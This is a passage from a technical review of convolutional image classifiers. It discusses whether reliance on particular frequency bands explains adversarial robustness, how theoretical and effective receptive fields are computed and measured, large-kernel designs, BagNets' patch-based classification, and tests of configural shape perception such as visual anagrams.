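Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how the power of adversarial perturbations was distributed across octaves in these networks. They then correlated each network's differences from the ordinary network with its gain in robustness. The correlation was 0.98 for 28 to 56 cycles per image, the band in which Subramanian and colleagues found people most sensitive to noise. It was 0.87 below 3.5 cycles, −0.81 for 56 to 112 cycles, and −0.67 for 7 to 14 cycles. Robustness therefore did not simply increase as the perturbations' power shifted to lower frequencies.

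The correlation of 0.98 is based on only ten networks, the seven guided ones and three controls. The networks also form a sequence from early to late brain regions, and anything that changes steadily along that sequence will correlate strongly with robustness, as shape bias and the smoothness of the network's output did. The octaves aren't independent either, because their shares of power add up to 100%, so a rise in one forces a fall elsewhere.

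### Steering networks to a band

To find out whether frequency reliance caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without any brain data and steered them to particular bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only the chosen band kept its phases. In the other bands they mixed in random phases:

φ′ = angle of [M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφ_r)].

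Here φ is the original phase of a grating, φ_r is a random phase, and M falls from 1 inside the chosen band to 0 far outside it, where the gratings are of little use to the network. The researchers left the test photographs unaltered and trained five networks for each setting. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, for strengths from 1/255 to 7/255.

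| Change to the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Only the band around 28 to 56 cycles intact | Clearly lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Only frequencies below 3.5 cycles intact | Equal or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies intact, with a gradual cut-off | Equal or slightly higher |
| Either the middle band or frequencies below 3.5 cycles intact | Lower |
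| Only the middle band scrambled | Lower |
| Only frequencies below 3.5 cycles scrambled | Lower by a larger amount |

The band with the nearly perfect correlation was thus the one that reduced robustness when researchers promoted it. The perturbation spectra showed more power in the intended bands, so the steering had worked. The combined training in the fourth row even gave a profile similar to that of the brain-guided networks, but it made the networks less robust than ordinary training did.

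Low frequencies fared better, but the networks' robustness did not match the size of their shifts towards low frequencies. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks the same way as the brain-guided ones, starting from pretrained weights. Networks steered to rely on frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks but were no more robust than any of them. Networks trained with a mixture of gradual cut-offs shifted up to four times as far, but were only as robust as the network guided by LO, a region late in the pathway, and that network had hardly shifted at all. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of robustness, the networks with the largest shifts should have been the most robust.

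Ordinary filtering did not improve robustness under any of the conditions, and it shifted frequency reliance less precisely than scrambling did. Shao and colleagues suggest that filtering only removes the other frequencies from some of the training images, while scrambling makes those frequencies misleading.

Brain guidance is best understood as a common cause of changes in a network's frequency profile and its robustness. It changes many properties at once, so these two change together even if neither produces the other. The intervention changes the profile alone, and shows that the profile is not enough to make a network robust, at least when it is imposed through training images. The profile may still contribute to robustness in the guided networks. To test that, researchers would have to guide a network with brain data while holding its frequency profile fixed, and measure how much of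 the robustness remained.

Another limit is that all the networks had the same 18-layer design and 50 classes. Steering networks through their training images also pushes each whole network towards one frequency band, whereas neighbouring neurons in the brain prefer different frequencies. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that building a mixture of preferences into the architecture might have a different effect.

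### Geometry instead of frequency

Networks that rely on the same frequency band can use different image features. For example, two networks can both rely on 28 to 56 cycles per image while one responds to the contour of an ear and the other to a patch of fur. Shao and colleagues therefore checked whether steering made the networks' internal representations more like those of the brain.

They showed 1,000 photographs to each network and calculated the distance between its activations for every pair of photographs. They did the same for one person's brain responses and compared the two lists of distances. Most steered networks resembled the brain no more than ordinary ones did. Strong training with a mixture of low-pass cut-offs modestly improved the match for two earlier regions, V1 and V4, but the brain-guided networks still resembled the brain much more closely.

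This led Shao and colleagues to propose that robustness comes from how the representations are arranged. As an object moves, turns or changes in size, the activations it produces form a continuous surface called a manifold. If each class forms a compact group of manifolds that a flat boundary can separate from the others, a small change to an image is less likely to move it across the boundary. A network that learns such an arrangement will rely on features that vary between objects but stay stable within each one. Coarse structure often meets that condition, while fine texture often does not, so frequency reliance would shift as a by-product.

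Their earlier work offers some support for the geometric explanation. The brain-guided networks had more compact and more easily separable classes, and training a network to copy only the coarse geometry of the brain's representations qualitatively reproduced the gain in robustness. The 2026 experiments did not manipulate geometry, so they are stronger evidence against the frequency explanation than for the geometric one. The geometric explanation also risks being true by definition, because a robust network is one whose classes stay well separated when the image changes slightly. To explain robustness, geometry measured on unaltered photographs would have to predict which networks withstand attack, and changing that geometry would have to change how robust they are.

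## How much of the image does a unit respond to?

Gratings extend across the whole image, so frequency experiments don't show how large a region a network combines information from. A network could recognise a zebra from one small patch of stripes or by comparing the stripes on the neck with those on the legs, and both methods would use similar frequencies. The receptive field of a unit at one position is the largest region of the image that can affect it. The network's design alone determines the size of this region, but the influence of each pixel inside it also depends on the weights and the image.

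### Calculating the receptive field

Let k(l) be the kernel width of layer l and s(l) its stride. The layer's receptive field is r(l) pixels wide, and neighbouring positions in its output lie j(l) input pixels apart. Starting from r(0) = j(0) = 1, each layer follows two rules:

r(l) = r(l − 1) + (k(l) − 1) · j(l − 1)

j(l) = j(l − 1) · s(l)

The kernel in layer l covers k(l) neighbouring positions in the layer below. One position contributes a region r(l − 1) pixels wide, and each of the others widens that region by the spacing, in pixels, between neighbouring positions. A stride of two doubles the amount that every later layer adds, but it does not widen the field of its own layer.

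VGG-16 has thirteen 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of one and five 2 × 2 pooling layers with a stride of two:

| Layers | Spacing j of the input (pixels) | Receptive field r after each layer (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions 1–2 | 1 | 3, 5 |
| Pooling 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolutions 3–4 | 2 | 10, 14 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolutions 5–7 | 4 | 24, 32, 40 |
| Pooling 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Convolutions 8–10 | 8 | 60, 76, 92 |
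| Pooling 4 | 8 | 100 |
| Convolutions 11–13 | 16 | 132, 164, 196 |
| Pooling 5 | 16 | 212 |

The first convolution adds 2 pixels and the last adds 32, although their kernels are the same size.

In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) solve the two rules for a whole network. If a network has several paths from input to output, they use the path with the largest field. The resulting field is 195 pixels wide for AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, 483 for a 50-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. In most networks designed since 2015, the field is wider than the image. Across the networks they compared, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of field size. They conjecture that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy.

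Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, derive the same rules but call the result the effective receptive field, a name most papers use for the smaller region that affects a unit appreciably.

### Why central pixels matter more

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that a central pixel can reach a unit through many paths and an outer pixel through only a few. In a stack of layers with a stride of one, no rectification and kernels three pixels wide whose weights are all 1, the number of paths to the unit from each pixel along one row is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two layers and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three. After twenty layers, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, and the centre pixel has about 377 million paths to the unit, while each outermost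 pixel has one.

Each path is a series of steps to the left, to the right or straight down. The share of paths that reach a given pixel therefore equals the probability that n random steps end there. A step with k equally likely positions has a variance of (k² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent steps add up. By the central limit theorem, the profile approaches a Gaussian curve with standard deviation

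σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

For twenty layers and k = 3, σ is √(20 · 8/12), or about 3.7 pixels. About 95% of a Gaussian lies within two standard deviations of its centre, so most of the influence along a row comes from the middle 15 of the 41 pixels. In two dimensions, the central 15 × 15 square holds about 92% of the influence but only 13% of the field's area. Four times as many layers would make the field almost four times as wide, at 161 pixels, but would only double σ. The share of the field's width that holds most of the influence therefore shrinks as 1/√n.

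Real kernels don't have equal weights. If the weights are random and average zero, the gradient (the rate at which the unit's activation changes when a pixel changes slightly) also averages zero. But Luo and colleagues show that its variance spreads from layer to layer just as the path counts do. The gradient's typical size is the square root of this variance, and taking the square root widens the profile by a factor of √2, to about 5.2 pixels in the example. In their simulations, effective width grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

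### Subsampling, dilation, shortcuts and training

When layers have different spacings, each contributes (k² − 1)/12 · j² to the variance, where j is the spacing of its input, so layers after subsampling contribute the most. In VGG-16, if max-pooling spread influence as evenly as averaging does, σ at the last convolution would be about 26 pixels, and the last three convolutions would contribute nearly three quarters of the variance. Two standard deviations on each side would cover 106 of the 196 pixels, a larger share than in the stack without subsampling.

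Dilation spreads a kernel's weights apart without adding any. When neighbouring weights are α pixels apart, a kernel of k weights spans α(k − 1) + 1 pixels. Luo and colleagues gave three layers of a fifteen-layer network dilations of 2, 4 and 8. With uniform weights, this would raise the effective field's standard deviation, σ, from 3.2 to 8.0 pixels. The effective field they observed was much larger and rectangular. Replacing the same number of layers with stride-two convolutions also enlarged it.

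Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so some of the signal bypasses the layer. Luo and colleagues found that this makes the effective field smaller. For example, if half of the influence bypassed each layer, σ would fall by a factor of √2, but the theoretical field would stay the same.

Training enlarges the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide to label every part of street scenes. The diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to almost 150 afterwards, but the field still covered only about 7% of the theoretical area. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with a theoretical field 74 pixels wide, the effective field also grew but did not fill the 32-pixel-wide image.

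The square-root law does not hold for all trained networks. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) fitted Gaussians to the effective receptive fields of pretrained ResNets, measured at the centre of the last convolutional layer on 224-pixel photographs of birds. The last column below shows what the variance formula gives for the same designs with uniform weights and no shortcuts.

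| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Theoretical field (pixels) | Measured σ (pixels) | σ from the formula (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 435 | 75 | 54 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 899 | 97 | 77 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 427 | 64 | 51 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 971 | 60 | 74 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1,451 | 60 | 89 |

The effective field widens from 18 to 34 layers, roughly as the formula predicts. From 50 to 152 layers it stays about the same, although the theoretical field more than triples. (ResNet-50 has a field of 427 pixels here and 483 in Araujo's list because the two implementations place their strides in different layers.)

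Accuracy does not follow either measure of field size. ResNet-34 has the widest effective field in the table and the second-lowest accuracy. This is evidence against using field size to predict accuracy, but it doesn't prove that a wider field is useless, because the networks also differ in depth and number of channels.

The effective receptive field can be a small fraction of the theoretical one and still cover most of an ordinary photograph. With σ = 60 pixels, two standard deviations on each side of the center span 240 pixels, which is wider than the image.

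### What gradients measure and what they miss

Researchers usually measure an effective field by computing the gradient of the activation at a layer's central position with respect to every pixel, then averaging the results over many images. The outcome depends on several choices.

Kim and colleagues discard negative gradients so that they cannot cancel positive ones. This would halve the measured field of the edge detector [1, −1] from the first section, because its gradient is 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right pixel. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) avoids this by using absolute values.

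The size also depends on how much influence a pixel must have to be counted. In the twenty-layer example, the region where influence is at least half of its peak is about 9 pixels wide. Luo and colleagues use a threshold of 4.55% of the peak, which would give 18 pixels. A threshold of 1% would give 22.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. At a black-to-white edge, the rectified output of the same edge detector is 0, and it stays at 0 if either pixel changes slightly. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though reversing the edge would activate the unit.

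Averaging over units and images can also hide structure. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern inside the Gaussian, in which some pixels had much less influence than their immediate neighbours. The pattern arises when a kernel of odd width moves two pixels at a time. A kernel three pixels wide, for example, covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them only once. Kim and colleagues removed the pattern by making these kernels one pixel wider and retraining. The retrained networks were slightly worse at classifying objects but better at detecting small disturbances in an image.

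Gradient maps also measure sensitivity and not reliance. The next section describes experiments that test reliance by removing distant pixels.

### Precise locations from wide fields

A unit with a wide receptive field can still encode position precisely. Suppose a unit is active only if one edge of an object lies in column 2 and another in column 6. Its receptive field is at least five columns wide, yet its activation locates the object to within one column.

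Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, tested whether features from a close relative of AlexNet keep information about where something lies within their field. They divided photographs into 16-pixel patches and replaced each one with the average of patches that had similar features, chosen from at least a million. With features from the third convolution, whose fields are 99 pixels wide, bicycle tyres replaced tyres and cats' eyes replaced eyes, in roughly the right positions. If the features recorded only what was somewhere in the field, the replacements would have come from random places within it.

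They then trained linear classifiers to name marked points on objects, such as a cat's left eye, from the features at that point. Classifiers using the best layer, which has a receptive field 131 pixels wide, named 56% of the points correctly on average over twenty categories. SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edge directions, reached 51% at its best size. The two methods were about equally accurate at matching points between two objects of the same class when a match could be off by 10% of the object's size (24.9% against 24.7%). With a tolerance of 2.5%, the network's features scored 4.1% and SIFT 3.6%.

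Long and colleagues also moved the classifiers one pixel at a time around the true points. For a cat's eye and nose, the strongest responses often clustered more tightly than the layer's 16-pixel spacing. This experiment covers only two kinds of point, but the classification results support the broader conclusion that these layers retain details of position.

Central weighting partly explains how features can localise to within a few pixels. With uniform weights, the layer with the 131-pixel field would have a σ of about 23 pixels. That is still too wide for such precision, so the features must also respond to how the parts inside the field are arranged.

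### Layers beyond the border

Once a unit's receptive field covers the whole image, further layers can combine information in new ways but cannot bring in new pixels. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) tested whether such layers still contribute. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to measure how well they already separated the classes.

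For VGG-16 and the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the recursion gives a receptive field of 40 pixels at the seventh convolution. The eighth convolution is therefore the first whose input has a receptive field wider than the image, and Richter and colleagues call it the border layer. Probe accuracy rose until about that layer and then stayed close to the full network's accuracy. The remaining layers mainly made the positions more alike, until a probe at any position did about as well as one at the centre. Other networks without shortcuts behaved the same way, including a version of VGG-19 in which dilation moved the border layer closer to the input.

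Shortcuts changed this pattern by letting features with small receptive fields skip some layers and be processed later. In ResNets, layers after the border kept improving probe accuracy. An 18-layer ResNet scored 84.6% with shortcuts and 79.1% without them.

Richter and colleagues also compared the ImageNet version of this ResNet with a version designed for CIFAR-10, which omits some of the early subsampling. The theoretical receptive field shrank from 413 to 109 pixels, and accuracy rose from 84.6% to 92.0%. With 34 layers, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 92.2%. They attribute the gain to a better match between receptive field and image size, but less subsampling also preserves detail. The ImageNet version reduces a 32-pixel image to a single position in its last stage, while the CIFAR-10 version keeps a 4 × 4 grid.

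Enlarging the images had a similar effect without adding any detail. The 18-layer network's accuracy rose from 84.6% at 32 pixels to 92.8% at 224, then fell to 86.8% at 1,024. At the largest size, the first half of the network contributed little, presumably because its units' receptive fields covered too small a part of each object.

Richter and colleagues also separated the effect of object size from that of image size. When they placed each 32-pixel photograph on a black 160-pixel canvas, the later layers contributed as little as they had with the original images. When they enlarged the photograph itself to 160 pixels, more layers contributed. The useful depth therefore depends on the size of the informative features, which image size indicates only roughly.

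### Networks with large kernels

For most of the 2010s, designers enlarged receptive fields by stacking 3 × 3 kernels. The variance formula suggests that this is inefficient. At the same spacing, a stack of fifteen 3-pixel kernels has the same theoretical receptive field as one 31-pixel kernel, but it takes 120 3-pixel kernels to match the larger kernel's variance.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built a CNN called RepLKNet with kernels of up to 31 × 31. To limit the cost, they used depth-wise convolutions, which apply a separate kernel to each channel instead of combining all channels at once. Going from 3 × 3 kernels to the largest ones increased computation by only 19%. They then measured effective fields on 50 ImageNet photographs enlarged to 1,024 pixels:

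| Network | Share of the image area that holds half of the contribution | Width of that square (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 183 |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 202 |
| RepLKNet, 13 × 13 kernels | 30.2% | 563 |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 31 × 31 | 43.2% | 673 |

Ding and colleagues argue that ResNets behave like collections of shallow networks, so extra layers widen the effective field very little. The difference in the table is large, but the ResNets' fields look small partly because the photographs were enlarged. A square 183 pixels wide would cover two thirds of the area of an ordinary 224-pixel image.

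The method also flattens the profiles, because Ding and colleagues add 1 to each pixel's total gradient and take the logarithm. A pixel with a total of 9 therefore gets half the score of a pixel with 99. How much this flattens a profile depends on the overall size of the network's gradients, which can differ between designs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

Widening the field with larger kernels improved RepLKNet's scene labelling more than its image classification. With kernels of 3, 7, 13 and up to 31, its ImageNet accuracy was 82.1%, 82.7%, 83.0% and 83.1%. When it labelled every pixel of a scene, the average overlap with the correct regions rose from 46.1% to 48.1%, 48.4% and 49.2%. Classification may level off partly because most of RepLKNet's layers work on a 14 × 14 grid when the image is 224 pixels wide, so a 13 × 13 kernel at the centre already covers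 nearly all of it.

Networks with large kernels also need a way to preserve small patterns. In MobileNet V2, a compact CNN, replacing 3 × 3 kernels with 13 × 13 ones raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5%. In a version without shortcuts, the same change lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 54.0%. Ding and colleagues suggest that shortcuts let a network combine receptive fields of many sizes. They raised the accuracy of the 13 × 13 network with shortcuts to 73.2% by training a 3 × 3 kernel alongside each large one and merging the two afterwards.

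Widening the field by dilation alone did not work in this network. Kernels with nine weights spread over 13 × 13 positions reached only 51.2%, compared with 72.5% for kernels that used all 169 positions. Both had the same theoretical field, so the loss must come from the gaps between the weights.

According to *WBMM* (2026), later designs used even larger kernels, with SLaK reaching 51 × 51 and PeLK 101 × 101, although PeLK's computation still grew with the square of kernel width. Other designs use smaller kernels. *WBMM* lists 13 × 13 for *UniRepLKNet* (2023), which uses large kernels mainly in its middle and later layers. In *LSNet* (2025), accuracy levelled off at a kernel width of about 7, and *UniConvNet* (2025) combines widths of 7, 9 and 11 for 224-pixel images.

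Zhang, Ding and Yue (2024) explain the reasoning behind such mixtures in *Scaling Up Your Kernels*. In an ordinary CNN, a 3 × 3 layer widens the receptive field, builds more complex patterns and adds depth all at once. They instead use a few large kernels to widen the receptive field, and layers that need less computation to build complex patterns and add depth.

The newest measurements also cover ordinary CNNs. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* measured ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs and found that the effective field roughly doubles from one stage to the next, in line with the stride between stages. The variance formula gives similar ratios of 2.1, 2.5 and 1.6.

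*Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) varied kernel size in U-Nets (CNNs that label each pixel) trained to trace blood vessels. As the kernels grew, the effective receptive field became a smaller fraction of the theoretical one. At a fixed depth, the formula predicts a drop of about 18% between kernel widths of 3 and 7, which accounts for part of this decline. Dilation enlarged the receptive field without improving the tracing, which the researchers take as a sign that the original network's effective field was already large enough for the task.

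## What can be recognised from small patches?

To find out whether a network needs distant pixels to recognise an object, researchers have built networks whose receptive fields are at most 33 pixels wide. They have also rearranged the parts of objects in test images to see whether ordinary networks' classifications change.

### Networks limited to small patches

Before 2012, many image classifiers counted how often each of a fixed list of local patterns occurred in a photograph and ignored where the patterns were. These bag-of-features classifiers ranked the correct class among their top five for up to 75% of ImageNet images (top-5 accuracy). Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a modern version, BagNet, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*.

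Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine channels without bringing in neighbouring pixels. By the rules of the previous section, five 3 × 3 convolutions with input spacings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels give a receptive field 33 pixels wide. Removing the last one reduces the width to 17 pixels, and removing the last two reduces it to 9. Brendel and Bethge trained a BagNet for each width.

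A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. The network then averages each class's scores over all patches:

ℓ(c) = (1/P) · Σ w(c) · h(x_p).

Here x_p is one of the P patches, h(x_p) is its list of features, and w(c) holds the classifier's weights for class c. The sum does not depend on the order of the patches. For example, a bag of two-pixel windows cannot distinguish the rows 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 and 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1. The first row has two dark bars of equal width, and the second has a one-pixel bar and a three-pixel bar, but both contain the pairs 1 0, 0 1 and 0 0 twice each and the pair 1 1 once.

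*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists how often each BagNet's first choice is correct. The last row repeats the ResNet-50 accuracy from the previous section.

| Patch width (pixels) | Share of a 224-pixel image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 41.4% |
| 17 | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| 33 | 2.2% | 61.3% |
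| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 100% | 76.1% |

The 17-pixel BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, and the 33-pixel BagNet reached 87.6%. These accuracies come from combining all the patches of an image, so they don't show that one patch is enough. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, the top-5 accuracy of the 33-pixel BagNet stayed within 3 to 4 points of its original value at some thresholds. The number of patches that favour a class therefore matters more than how strongly each one favours it.

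Because every patch has its own score, it is easy to see what the network responds to. The strongest evidence for a flamingo was its beak, and for a groom it was the place where the suit meets the neck. The network identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It misclassified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber near the top. Many of these cues are local shapes rather than textures. A BagNet can even use an object's global shape if the object fits inside a 33-pixel window.

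### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

Brendel and Bethge argue that many ordinary networks use a strategy similar to that of BagNets, at least in part. They compared BagNets with VGG-16 and several deeper networks. VGG-16's class scores had correlations of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 with those of BagNets using patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels, and BagNets and ordinary networks tended to do badly on the same classes. This is weak evidence of a shared strategy, because any two accurate classifiers will have correlated scores, and some classes are hard for every method.

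They also scrambled photographs using a texture-synthesis algorithm, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until its hidden activations have the same overall statistics as those of the original. This largely preserves local patterns but moves them around. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. However, the test favours VGG-16 because the algorithm reproduces the activation statistics of a VGG network. Statistics from late layers, whose receptive fields cover most of the image, may also preserve some of the arrangement. The algorithm does not work for ResNets or DenseNets, another family of CNNs with shortcuts, and nobody fully understands why.

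A third test measured whether distant parts of an image interact. Let ℓ(x) be the score of a class for image x, and let each δ_i be a change to a different part of the image. If the changes are more than one patch width apart, a BagNet satisfies

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδ_i) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ_i)].

Under this equation, covering several parts at once lowers the score by the sum of the drops from covering each part alone. Brendel and Bethge covered about a quarter of each image with squares of its average local colour and calculated the correlation between the two sides of the equation. For VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

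The lack of interaction shows that VGG-16 adds up evidence from distant parts of the image, but not that it ignores where those parts are. A linear classifier with a separate weight for every pixel satisfies the equation exactly, yet swapping two parts of the image can change its score.

Brendel and Bethge next used the BagNets' patch scores to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They covered the 100 highest-scoring squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and recorded the average probability still assigned to the leading class. For comparison, they also chose squares using four standard methods that calculate each pixel's importance from the tested network itself.

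| Tested network | Squares chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet | Squares chosen by the best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The parts of an image that matter to a BagNet clearly matter to ordinary networks too, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks ignore how the parts are arranged. A network that recognised a bicycle from the arrangement of its wheels and frame would also fail if someone covered the wheels.

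BagNets show that local evidence gathered from the whole image is enough to classify much of ImageNet, but not that unrestricted networks use only local evidence. The 15-point gap between the 33-pixel BagNet and ResNet-50 suggests that wider context helps, although the two networks also differ in their number of weights. The gap also does not measure how often ResNet-50 uses wide context, because it may do so even on photographs that a BagNet classifies correctly.

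### Window size and frequency

A grating of f cycles per image repeats every N/f pixels in an image N pixels wide, so a window of w pixels contains a full cycle only if f is at least N/w. For a 224-pixel image, this minimum is about 7 cycles per image for a 33-pixel window, 13 for a 17-pixel window and 25 for a 9-pixel window. If every octave holds equal energy, the frequencies below these minimums contain about 41%, 55% and 68% of a photograph's energy.

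The limit for the 33-pixel window is about 7 cycles, the bottom of the 7-to-56-cycle range where Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy depends most on frequency. This may help explain why the 33-pixel BagNet does so well. Most of that range is below the limit for a 9-pixel window, yet the 9-pixel BagNet still classifies 41% of photographs correctly.

A grating with a frequency below N/w still appears in the window as a brightness gradient, so N/w is not a sharp cut-off. For example, a grating of two cycles per image with an amplitude of 0.2 has a period of 112 pixels. Where it is steepest, brightness changes by 0.31 across a 33-pixel window and by 0.09 across a 9-pixel one. Near a crest, the window is almost uniformly bright.

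Low-frequency gratings cannot be told apart within a small window. In a 9-pixel window, the ramp produced by a one-cycle grating with an amplitude of 0.4 differs by less than 1% from the ramp produced by the two-cycle grating. To distinguish them, a network would have to compare brightness at distant positions, and a BagNet discards those positions when it averages.

A network that sees only small patches can still use low frequencies. It can recover an image's average colour, which is the zero-frequency component, by averaging the colours of the patches, so a BagNet could use the colour shortcut that Şirin and colleagues found in photographs of ground surfaces. Conversely, a network that measures the distance between two thin lines on opposite sides of an image needs a wide receptive field, although the lines may consist mostly of high frequencies.

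### Outlines and scrambled parts

Testing whether ordinary networks use the arrangement of an object's parts requires images that change the arrangement but keep the parts, or the reverse. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran several such tests on AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses.

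They first used 40 outline drawings that people recognised easily. VGG-19 got two right and AlexNet one. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the drawings, probably because thin black lines on white resemble an addressed envelope. With 40 solid black silhouettes, VGG-19 got 20 right and AlexNet 15. When the silhouettes were white on black, VGG-19 got only seven right, so its success with silhouettes depended on surface brightness.

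Silhouettes contain both local and global shape. To separate them, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and made two altered versions of each. One had its parts rearranged, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. The other kept the overall shape but had a sawtooth edge. A separate group of ten people saw each version for one second.

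| Silhouettes | Recognised by VGG-19 | Recognised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The only object with rearranged parts that VGG-19 got wrong was a shirt, which it labelled "sweatshirt". The contrast with people is large, but it is based on only six images, and VGG-19 still gave the correct class an average of 2.26 times as much probability when the parts were in their normal places.

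The sawtooth result is weaker evidence that the network lacks access to global shape. The jagged edges often led VGG-19 to output labels for curly-haired dogs, so it may have had some information about the overall shape that the edges outweighed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a network may capture shape without its outputs revealing it, which they call the latency problem. Their experiments show that local contours dominate VGG-19's outputs, which is narrower than their conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape.

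Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used a larger set of animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. They also concluded that deep networks lack people's sensitivity to configuration, the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration.

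### Two animals from the same pieces

To avoid these problems, Doshi and colleagues generated visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show different animals. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant. They used a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model predicted the noise for both arrangements, and the program combined the two predictions so that the pieces came to fit both animals.

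The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing gives 1/81, or 1.2%. A classifier that only counted the pieces would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same answer.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
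| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | Unlabelled photographs | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Photographs with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The scores of the best of the 86 models approached those of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. The two ViT-B/16 models have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but very different configural scores, so a transformer design alone is not enough for a high score. It is less clear whether a CNN could reach one, because all the highest scorers were transformers trained on captions or without labels. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that CNNs and transformers trained on labels both fail the test, even when their accuracy matches that of high-scoring models.

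A network can also score low for reasons other than insensitivity to arrangement. The pictures imitate black paintings on a grey background, so they look unlike ImageNet photographs. A network with a 41% chance of recognising each picture, independently of the other picture in the pair, would get 17% of the pairs right, the same as ResNet-50. Testing the networks on ordinary pictures of the same animals in the same style would show how much of the failure comes from the style.

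The BagNets' scores amount to four, one and two correct pairs for patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels. Doshi and colleagues take this as evidence that networks cannot pass the test by using the seams between pieces, because BagNet windows cross those seams. But this evidence covers only small windows. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network that combined two or three neighbouring pieces might do much better than a BagNet without representing the whole animal.

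The researchers tested the role of distance directly in DINOv2, which divides an image into 14-pixel patches and passes information between them through attention. When they restricted attention in one middle layer to patches at most one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. When they blocked those nearby patches instead, the score hardly changed. Restricting attention to nearby patches had less effect on the low-scoring ViT-B/16.

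The test for CNNs compared activations instead, because CNNs have no attention to restrict. In every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained on captions, the pictures of the same animal had more similar activations.

Other results also link the use of configuration to training. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 1,000 models could recognise objects broken into fragments. Most models scored barely above chance, and only those trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. People recognised objects more easily when the fragments followed the contour's direction than when they had no direction. Models that showed the same advantage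 did better on the task, and the advantage grew with the size of the training set.

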